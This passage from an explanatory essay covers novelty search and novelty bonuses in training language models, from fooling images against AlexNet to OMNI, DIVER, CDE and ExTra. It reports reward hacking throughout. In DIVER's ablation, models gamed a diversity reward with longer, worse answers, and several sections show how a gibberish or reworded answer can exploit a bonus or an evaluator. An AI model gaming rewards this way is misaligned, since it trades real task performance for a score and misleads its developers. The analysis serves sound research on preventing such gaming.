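They also found that some descriptors make a diverse, high-quality collection harder to find, and that on very deceptive problems the search may miss the best solutions. A descriptor works well when new behavior tends to bring better performance, as with final position in a maze. The number of legs doesn't have this property, though people may want a collection of creatures that vary in leg count. They address this by running the search with several descriptors at once.

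The local score is still a task score, and if it has a weakness, quality-diversity will search every cell of the archive for a way to exploit it.

### Letting a network decide what is different

In many domains, such as images, nobody can write a good criterion or descriptor. An image of 256 by 256 pixels with three color values each contains 196,608 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, the average squared difference between two frames of static is 1/6 per number. A church and a bird photographed against similar skies might differ by 0.2 per number, which is 0.04 when squared. By that measure, a second frame of static is about four times as novel as the bird, and new static can be generated indefinitely.

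The Innovation Engine, a 2015 algorithm, measures novelty using a neural network that recognizes objects, rather than the distance between pixels. A church and an obelisk count as different, but two frames of static no longer do just because their pixels differ. Its designers tested a simplified version on images and thought the results suggested that such a system might one day produce an endless stream of interesting designs.

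The same group published a much less comforting result that year in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015). They used MAP-Elites with one cell for each of the 1,000 object classes that the well-known network AlexNet had learned from 1.3 million photographs. Each new image competed for all 1,000 cells, and its fitness in a cell was AlexNet's confidence that it belonged to that class.

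The program found many images that people couldn't recognize but that AlexNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues had it build images in two ways. In one, each pixel mutated independently, which gives something like static. In the other, a small evolved network computed each pixel's color from its coordinates, which gives symmetrical and repeating patterns. They also tested a network that classifies handwritten digits.

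| Network | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet was harder to fool with static than the digit network was, but images made of independent pixels still reached 99% confidence in 45 of the 1,000 classes. For the patterned images, AlexNet's median confidence was similar to its confidence on real photographs. Confidence therefore no longer distinguished recognizable pictures from unrecognizable ones, as in the weak form of Goodhart's law.

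An image only has to contain something that distinguishes its class from the others to score highly, so the search's "baseball" had red stitching on a white background but no ball. Repeating a feature often raised the score a little more. Checking the images with a second network would catch only some of them, because others fooled both networks, even when the two had different designs.

The method of drawing the images didn't cause the problem. On the website Picbreeder, people had evolved images with the same kind of coordinate-based network by choosing the ones they liked as parents. Many of these images looked like real objects, and AlexNet's top guess often matched the name the user had given the image.

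The network did keep the archive varied. Nguyen and colleagues were surprised by how much the images differed, though closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, tended to get similar ones. The classes worked much better than raw pixels as a definition of difference, but the confidence score failed as evidence that an image showed anything.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

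In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that Goodhart's law applies to all hand-written measures of novelty and interest. They include learning progress, which handles noise fairly well, because an agent can make real progress on an endless series of pointless tasks, such as arranging cutlery in slightly new ways.

OMNI applies two filters to the tasks an agent might practice. The first is learning progress, measured by how much the agent's success rate on a task has changed recently. The second is a language model's judgment of which remaining tasks people would find interesting, given a description of the environment and a list of the tasks the agent already does well. OMNI multiplies the weight of each task the model judges boring by 0.001, then draws training tasks in proportion to the weights.

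The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They chose 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, and added 90 boring ones that only changed the number, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. If all 105 tasks showed equal progress, the agent would spend 14% of its training on the interesting ones without the second filter and 99% with it. (The pool also contained 1,023 impossible tasks, which learning progress should screen out.)

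The second environment was BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and the third was a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. In the kitchen, GPT-4 generated the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20%, or 60% in the kitchen.

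| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI agents learned more tasks overall in Crafter, even though they trained almost entirely on the interesting ones. Many boring tasks were repeats of interesting ones, so practice probably carried over. The language model also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of two interesting ones or rewordings of one. In Crafter and BabyAI, it did almost as well as an ideal judge built for comparison.

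The Crafter and BabyAI results are good evidence that an agent guided by learning progress alone wastes time on trivial variants. They are weaker evidence that a language model knows what is interesting, because the researchers decided which tasks were boring and gave the model examples of the choice they wanted. The kitchen test also doesn't separate how interesting a task is from how hard it is. The other two methods drew random tasks with up to ten steps, most of them too hard, while the researchers told GPT-4 to suggest tasks the agent could learn. Each method's score counted only the tasks it had sampled.

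None of these experiments tested whether the judge could be gamed. The agent earned reward by completing tasks, so nothing trained it to make them look interesting. Zhang and colleagues write that any model will reveal pathologies once something optimizes against it, such as a task generator trained to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting.

### What mathematicians single out

A language model's idea of what interests people may also be wrong before anyone optimizes against it. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested this possibility in mathematics, where people leave a record of the results they value. The main source was Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked theorems. Gangloff looked at three groups: theorems that contributors had marked as a file's main results, theorems on curated lists, and theorems with a name of their own.

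Each measure in the table ranks theorems within a field. The figures give the chance that a measure ranks a theorem mathematicians singled out above one they didn't, so guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Use by later theorems | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
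| All features available once the theorem is proved | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model, shown the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Features and language model together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

No single feature did as well as the combination. Gangloff gives counterexamples to several popular measures. Ranking theorems by the length of their proofs relative to their statements would favor some routine calculations over Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which has a very short proof. Ranking them by novelty could favor a dull generalization over a reformulation that simplifies many other proofs but contains no new fact.

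When the language model could also read the proof, it matched the combined features on marked and named theorems and beat them on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on the lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that courses and surveys treat as landmarks. An agent exploring new mathematics can't rely on that knowledge, because its own results aren't in the canon yet. Memory of particular papers doesn't explain the model's performance, since it did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones.

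The study also tested how well the judges ranked original results above trivial variants. For 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out, a language model wrote duller versions, such as special cases and weaker statements. With the most trivial versions removed, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for random choice. The features reached 62%, mostly because they included how predictable the statement was from the text before it in the file. Authors write that text with the coming theorem in mind, so it helps identify the original. In a test without the predictability features, the remaining ones ranked the original first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice, and this small advantage didn't carry over to kinds of variant that weren't in the training data.

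Failing to catch near-copies is a serious weakness in a novelty filter, because a system can produce them with little effort when it is pursuing novelty. OMNI's judge handled "collect seven pieces of wood" well, but the theorem variants were harder to distinguish from new theorems.

New definitions are a problem too. Gangloff scored the ranking of definitions in the same way, so guessing would again get 50%. The language model ranked a definition that Mathlib's contributors had marked as important above an unmarked one only 55% of the time. Ranking by the features available at the outset was right 61% of the time, and ranking by later use 68%. Definitions seem to be valuable for the theorems they make possible, so they are a good example of stepping stones, whose worth is hard to judge when they first appear.

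Mathematicians agreed more than one might expect. A single set of feature weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power in all three Mathlib groups, and giving each field its own weights didn't help. But the weights describe theorems whose authors weren't trying to score well on them. The weights favor proofs that are long relative to the statement and draw on several fields, so an agent rewarded for a high score could take needless detours through other fields. Gangloff also notes that whether a theorem is singled out is an imperfect proxy for interest, since authors may choose one because it is useful for teaching.

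### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to define worthwhile novelty without naming its content. An observer watches a system produce a series of outputs and learns to predict them. Write loss(t, T) for the observer's expected error on output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

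- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is an output T′ further on with loss(t, T′) > loss(t, T). Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- **Learnability:** if t′ lies between t and T, then loss(t′, T) < loss(t, T). Seeing more of the past always makes a future output easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues describe learnability as a generalization of the minimal criterion that candidates must meet to reproduce. Their examples include AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go. During training, it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who could improve by studying them.

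To see how the definition excludes a noisy TV, take a screen with one pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The observer forecasts the average of the t frames seen so far. The expected squared error on any later frame has two parts, 0.25 from the randomness of that frame and 0.25/t from the error in the average:

loss(t, T) = 0.25 + 0.25/t

The loss is 0.5 after one frame, 0.275 after 10, and 0.2525 after 100. It keeps falling as t grows, so the TV is learnable. But T doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so after 10 frames the loss is 0.275 for both the next frame and the frame a million steps later. No later frame is harder to predict than an earlier one, so the TV isn't novel.

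A remote control that switches to an arbitrary new channel may restore novelty, because the next channel can be unlike anything the observer has seen. But learnability then fails, because if the channels are unrelated, an observer who has watched seven can predict the eighth no better than one who has watched three.

Prediction error can't make this distinction because it measures only how wrong the current forecast is. The definition compares forecasts made at different times and for different outputs, so constant noise cancels out.

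Noise that builds up doesn't cancel. Suppose the screen shows a running total that goes up by 1 for heads and down by 1 for tails. The observer's best forecast of the final total is the latest total, and its expected squared error is the number of tosses still to come, T − t.

| Screen | Frame 101, after 10 frames | Frame 101, after 100 frames | Frame 1,001, after 10 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel | 0.275 | 0.2525 | 0.275 |
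| Running total | 91 | 1 | 991 |

The running total meets both conditions, because frame 1,001 is harder to predict than frame 101, and frame 101 becomes easier to predict as more frames go by. But each step is still a coin toss, and the screen never shows anything worth knowing.

Hughes and colleagues' definition leaves this to the observer rather than to mathematics. The observer chooses the loss function, which determines what is interesting. An observer who doesn't care about the total can use a loss that ignores it, just as a research student ignores the font of a paper. So the two conditions identify worthwhile novelty only if someone has already put a good judgment of worth into the loss.

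A system can also meet both conditions without having explored thoroughly. Researchers found simple strategies, easy enough for amateurs to learn, that beat programs modeled on AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero. The programs had found a long series of surprising and instructive strategies but missed some basic ones. Hughes and colleagues also warn that in a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system may end up producing obscure theorems.

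### When the observer becomes the target

In the definition, the observer only watches. To guide a search, its judgments have to feed back into the system, and Hughes and colleagues call an observer whose judgments do so a proxy observer. They suggest using language models as proxy observers and cite OMNI as an example.

They require the loss to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's outputs, make up its own, and find those novel and learnable. This rule stops the observer from cheating, but the system still can. Because the loss never changes, a system that optimizes against it can keep searching until it finds a weakness, as happened with the evolved images and AlexNet.

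Zhang and colleagues propose updating the judge instead. People would rate the tasks the judge approves, and the judge would train on their ratings as often as necessary. Nguyen and colleagues had already tried something similar with their networks. They evolved a batch of fooling images, added them to the training data under a new label, and trained a new network. Each new digit network learned to recognize the old fooling images, but even after many rounds, evolution still produced new images that fooled it.

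That experiment's result may not hold for language models, which have learned from far more data than a small model that reads digits. Human ratings could also correct a judge in ways that an extra label can't. But they can correct a weakness only after the search has exploited it and someone has noticed.

Gaming becomes harder to notice as outputs become more advanced. Hughes and colleagues point out that an average Go player eventually stops learning from a superhuman program because its style is too unfamiliar. The program is then no longer open-ended for that player, though an expert may still be learning from it. Ratings from people who can't follow the output do little to correct gaming, because a system can optimize for them just by appearing profound.

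Picbreeder avoided much of this by having people choose the parents of each generation, which works for pictures because people can judge them at a glance. Gangloff notes that research agents already produce ideas and conjectures faster than anyone can read them.

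## Novelty bonuses in training language models

A program can judge some of a language model's outputs, for example by comparing the answer to a math problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. Developers use such checks as rewards in training, and several groups have recently added novelty bonuses to these rewards.

One reason is that hard problems often return no reward. In the terms of reinforcement learning, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, lay them out, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The reward typically comes only at the end. A popular training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, scores each one 1 or 0, and compares them:

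advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. If every answer in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get all eight answers in a group wrong about 92% of the time.

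Training also narrows what a model writes. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, found that training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised pass@k when k was small but lowered it when k was in the hundreds. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, found what may be the same narrowing within individual answers. They trained a model on logic puzzles and tested it on hard math. Reinforcement learning cut the number of times the model tried out a hypothesis from 2.0 to 0.6 per answer, and the number of times it backtracked from 0.41 to 0.08.

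The text changes only when the language model adds a token, so all the randomness comes from the model, as Yang and colleagues point out. This means the environment has no noisy TV, an outside source of randomness that keeps producing novel observations. But a model can still earn novelty bonuses by writing gibberish.

### What counts as a new answer

The simplest measure is how improbable the words are. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, use

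surprise = −(1/T) × sum over the T tokens of log(probability the model gave the token)

A perplexity bonus applies prediction-error curiosity to the model's own writing, rewarding text to which the model assigned low probability. The measure used is strictly the logarithm of perplexity. It is 0.11 if the model gave each token a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave each token 1%. Gibberish therefore scores very well, and so does a routine solution written in strange English.

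*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVER, a method that compares the answers within a group. One version gives an answer a higher score the fewer word sequences it shares with the others. Another uses the fraction of its formulas that appear in no other answer. With this second version, an answer with ten formulas, two of them unique, would score 0.2. Adding 40 pointless formulas that no other answer contains would raise the score to 42/50, or 0.84.

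A third approach uses sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that are meant to be similar for texts with similar meanings. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty as 1 minus the similarity between an answer and the closest other correct answer to the same problem. This score should be harder to inflate by rewording, but embeddings can also miss real differences. Dai and colleagues tried sorting answers into cells by their embeddings and rewarding answers in rarely visited cells. Most answers landed in the same cell or neighboring ones, so the visit counts reflected little of how the solutions differed.

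Tuyls and colleagues look for rare directions in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They average these over an answer to get a vector h, and compute what is known as an elliptical bonus:

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + sum of hhᵀ over the answers in the group

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant that ensures Σ has an inverse. Suppose h has two numbers, λ is 1, three answers have h = (1, 0), and a fourth has h = (0, 1). Σ then has 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The three similar answers get a bonus of 1/4 each, and the fourth gets 1/2. The bonus is always below 1, but an incoherent answer can receive it as easily as an original one.

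There is some evidence that incoherent answers fool this measure. Before using it in training, Tuyls and colleagues used it to pick answers from a large pool, always taking the one with the highest bonus given those already picked. For most models, this found correct answers with fewer checks than random picking, though some weak models got no benefit or did worse. It also didn't help when they generated the pool at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. They suspect the less coherent answers looked novel without being correct.

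### Four answers to one problem

Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem. Two are correct, one has a small error, and one is gibberish. The novelty scores below are invented, and the total reward is correctness (1 or 0) plus novelty. The last three columns show the GRPO advantage with no bonus, with a bonus for every answer, and with a bonus for correct answers only (a correctness gate).

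| Answer | Novelty | No bonus | Bonus for all | Bonus with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Correct, unusual method | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| Small slip in usual method | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.61 | −0.99 |
| Gibberish | 0.9 | −1.00 | 0.05 | −0.99 |

Without the gate, training makes the gibberish slightly more likely and penalizes the near miss more heavily than before, whereas with the gate, training discourages both equally.

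Suppose the problem is harder and the first two answers are also wrong, with the same novelty scores. Without the gate, the advantages are −0.84, 0.08, −0.84 and 1.61, so the model learns most from gibberish. The gate sets all four to zero, which prevents the damage but also turns off the bonus on exactly the problems that returned no reward.

### What happens without the gate

DIVER uses both a gate and a clip:

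reward = correctness + λ × clip(diversity, 0, σ) × (1 if correct, 0 if not)

The clip caps the diversity score at σ, and the weight λ shrinks during training. The gate resembles the minimal criterion in evolutionary search, which candidates must meet before they can compete on novelty.

Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that the diversity reward, before the gate and clip, leaves the best policy unchanged. They define the reward for each token as the change in diversity from the previous step. Rewards of this form are known to be harmless under certain conditions, one of which is that the diversity term ends at the same value however the episode ends. That condition doesn't hold here. By their own calculation, when the rewards for each token are added up, everything cancels except the diversity of the finished answer. The more diverse of two correct answers therefore gets a higher reward,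 so the protection has to come from the other safeguards.

In an ablation, they tested the gate by training models with the diversity reward for correct answers only, for all answers, for wrong answers only, and for all answers with a penalty on length. When wrong answers could earn the reward, answers became far longer and test accuracy fell severely. Longer answers earned more diversity reward, as in the example with the 40 pointless formulas. The length penalty kept answers from growing, but accuracy remained poor, which suggests that length wasn't the only problem. The model with the gate avoided both the growth in length and the loss of accuracy.

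This is a measured case of gaming, and it fits the strong form of Goodhart's law because the models learned to collect more of the bonus and their answers got worse as a result. The comparison varies who gets the bonus and doesn't isolate the effect of the clip.

With the safeguards in place, the best version of DIVER averaged 43.1% on six math benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO variant tuned to explore more. Its largest pass@32 gain over the best competing method was 6.7 points on AIME 2025, or two of the competition's 30 problems.

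### A cap that still pays wrong answers

CDE has no gate. It caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × surprise)

Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1. When the weight ω is 1, a correct answer scores between 1 and 1.33 and a wrong one between −1 and −0.67, so a wrong answer cannot outscore a correct one, however surprising it is.

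The bonus applies to wrong answers by design, so that a confident mistake is penalized more than a hesitant one. This seems to have worked. Under ordinary GRPO, the model was at first more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this gap disappeared during training. With the bonus, the gap remained, so the model's confidence was still a clue to whether an answer was right.

The cap protects less than it appears to. It keeps gibberish from beating a correct answer, but some groups have no correct answer, and GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group. If the four wrong answers from the earlier example have surprise scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9, the cap reduces their bonuses to 0.1, 0.33, 0.1 and 0.33. The advantages are then −1, 1, −1 and 1, so training still strongly reinforces the gibberish. Making ω ten times smaller would not change the advantages,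 because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that is also ten times smaller.

The bonus raised GRPO's average on four math benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6% when Dai and colleagues kept ω high at first and then dropped it abruptly. With a constant ω, the average stayed at 48.2%, and the share of AIME problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts (pass@16) fell by about three points in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, even though the bonus was meant to broaden the model's answers.

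Dai and colleagues say they capped the bonus partly to prevent reward hacking, but they kept the cap on in all these runs, so their results don't show whether a model would have gamed an uncapped bonus. Models rarely write gibberish to begin with, which probably limits such gaming, because training can only reinforce what the model writes.

### Adding novelty after normalization

ExTra has a correctness gate like DIVER's, but adds the bonus after GRPO has computed the advantages:

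final advantage = GRPO advantage + γ × novelty × (1 if correct, 0 if not)

Whether the novelty bonus is added before or after normalization matters most on easy problems. Suppose all four answers are correct, with novelty scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. If the bonus is added before normalization, GRPO magnifies the 0.02 difference into advantages of −0.58 for the first three answers and 1.73 for the fourth. Training then pushes the model away from three correct answers because the fourth scored slightly higher on novelty. ExTra adds the bonus after normalization, so with γ = 1 the advantages are 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. DIVER adds its bonus before normalization, so it can magnify small differences in this way.

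Hu and colleagues tested ExTra on six math benchmarks, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Average pass@1 rose from 47.1% with GRPO to 52.0% with ExTra, and average pass@16 rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. The novelty bonus alone produced most of the improvement, raising pass@1 by 4.0 points and pass@16 by 4.2. They call the gate essential, but none of their ablations removes it, so they too guarded against gaming without measuring it.

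They did vary γ, with the gate on throughout and the rest of ExTra unchanged.

| Novelty weight γ | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

At a weight of 5, the model did worse than with plain GRPO on both measures, even though wrong answers earned no bonus. The gate therefore doesn't make the novelty bonus safe at every weight. It isn't clear whether the model was producing novelty in some useless way or the large bonuses made training unstable.

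### Surprise relative to a frozen model

In CDE, surprise depends on the model in training, so what counts as novel changes as the model does. Maniparambil and colleagues measure it with a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. They take the 100 most surprising tokens in each answer, average their surprise, and compare the result with that of the other correct answers to the same problem:

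reward = task reward + 0.1 × z × (1 if correct, 0 if not)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer's surprise exceeds the average for the correct answers, clipped to between −2 and 2. The bonus therefore ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, and a correct answer can lose reward for being less surprising than average.

The bonus uses only the 100 most surprising tokens because the answers run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable. The average surprise over a whole answer hardly varied between answers to the same puzzle (a standard deviation of 0.024), while the average over the top 100 tokens varied about eleven times as much. This makes the bonus more sensitive to unusual decisions, but it also means that 0.4% of the text determines the score. A correct answer with a hundred bizarre tokens inserted would score as highly original and still pass the correctness gate.

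The bonus restored some of the lost behavior. Backtracking returned to its earlier rate, and hypotheses per answer rose from 0.6 to 1.2. On a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, pass@32 was 23% before reinforcement learning, 29% after ordinary training, and 36% with the bonus. The two trained models differed on 25 problems, of which the model with the bonus solved 16 and the ordinary one solved 9. A split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time if the models were equally good, so this is suggestive evidence at best that the bonus improved pass@32.

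The bonus also lowered accuracy on two of the four types of puzzle the models trained on. At the checkpoint that did best in math, accuracy was 46.0% on one type, compared with 79.5% without the bonus, and 47.0% on another, compared with 57.0%. Accuracy on the remaining two types was higher with the bonus.

Before the full experiment, Maniparambil and colleagues ran smaller pilots with two of the four puzzles and shorter answers. Two pilots used an entropy advantage, which gives extra credit to tokens chosen when the model was unsure what to write next. Their best pass@32 scores on the olympiad problems were 17% and 14%, compared with 28% for the frozen-reference bonus in the same setup. The 29% baseline is less comparable because it comes from the full-size setup, and there is no score for ordinary training at pilot scale. Adding entropy directly to the training objective also reached 28%,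 but that run peaked after five steps and then got worse.

The entropy-advantage runs failed, but that doesn't establish gaming. Showing gaming would require evidence that entropy rose as the answers got worse, as length did in the DIVER runs, but the pilot results include only the scores.

### Training without a gate

The DIVER ablation suggests that any bonus for wrong answers is dangerous, but Tuyls and colleagues got good results with a formula that has no gate:

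reward = correctness + β × elliptical bonus

On AIME 2024, the model trained with the novelty bonus solved as many problems with 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained model did with 256. On three math benchmarks, its pass@k for large k matched or exceeded the original model's, so the bonus counteracted the narrowing that GRPO causes.

Several features of the bonus could explain why this worked. It can't exceed 1, and it is averaged over tokens, so a longer answer doesn't automatically earn more. Tuyls and colleagues also compress the hidden states with a new random projection at every training step. They did this to reward novelty in more directions, but it also gives the model no fixed target. Their results don't show which of these features matters.

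They also report that the trained model's answers were less likely under the original model, and take this as a sign of new behavior. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model that had learned to write strangely would also produce unlikely answers. The pass@k results are more convincing because they depend on correct answers.

### What the gate lets through

A correctness gate usually checks only the final answer. An incoherent solution that happens to end with the right answer passes the gate and may earn the largest novelty bonus in its group. This matters most when answers are easy to guess, as with multiple-choice questions.

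More commonly, a model could solve a problem the same way every time and change only the wording. ExTra's ablations suggest that this limits how much a bonus can help. When Hu and colleagues replaced embeddings with a count of new four-word sequences, pass@1 fell only from 52.0% to 51.0%, but pass@16 fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. The model probably earned much of that bonus with new wording rather than new ways to solve problems. DAPO, a training method without a novelty bonus, produced slightly more varied four-word sequences than ExTra, yet its pass@16 was only 63.6%.

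Embeddings narrow this loophole but don't close it. ExTra stores only the six most recent correct answers to each problem, so a model could in principle keep earning the bonus by rotating through enough phrasings. A capped archive in novelty search can reward old behaviors again in much the same way. The bonuses in DIVER and in the work of Tuyls and colleagues compare an answer only with others from the same round, so they can reward the same unusual solution every time the problem comes up.

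Hu and colleagues used another language model to rank solutions by completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency, and it ranked DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases. They conclude that their diversity measures capture more than surface variation. But a ranking of solutions by quality can't show whether one model's solutions to the same problem differed in substance.

### What the gate throws away

A novelty bonus gated on correctness gives zero to every wrong solution. A solution that finds the key idea and then makes an arithmetic mistake gets the same zero as gibberish, although the model may need to build on it to reach a correct answer. When all of the model's solutions to a problem are wrong, the bonus doesn't favor the more promising ones.

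ExTra tries to recover some of this with a second mechanism. When every answer to a problem is wrong, it cuts the answers into partial solutions, picks the opening that the model wrote with the least uncertainty, and later has the model continue from there. The theory is that coherent reasoning involves less uncertainty.

Hu and colleagues tested this theory on 600 partial solutions by having the model finish each one 16 times. Partial solutions with lower uncertainty led to correct endings more often, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.23. Compared with GRPO, the mechanism without the novelty bonus raised pass@1 by 0.9 points but lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points. Choosing the most confident opening tends to reinforce what the model already does, so ExTra relies on the novelty bonus to keep the choices varied.
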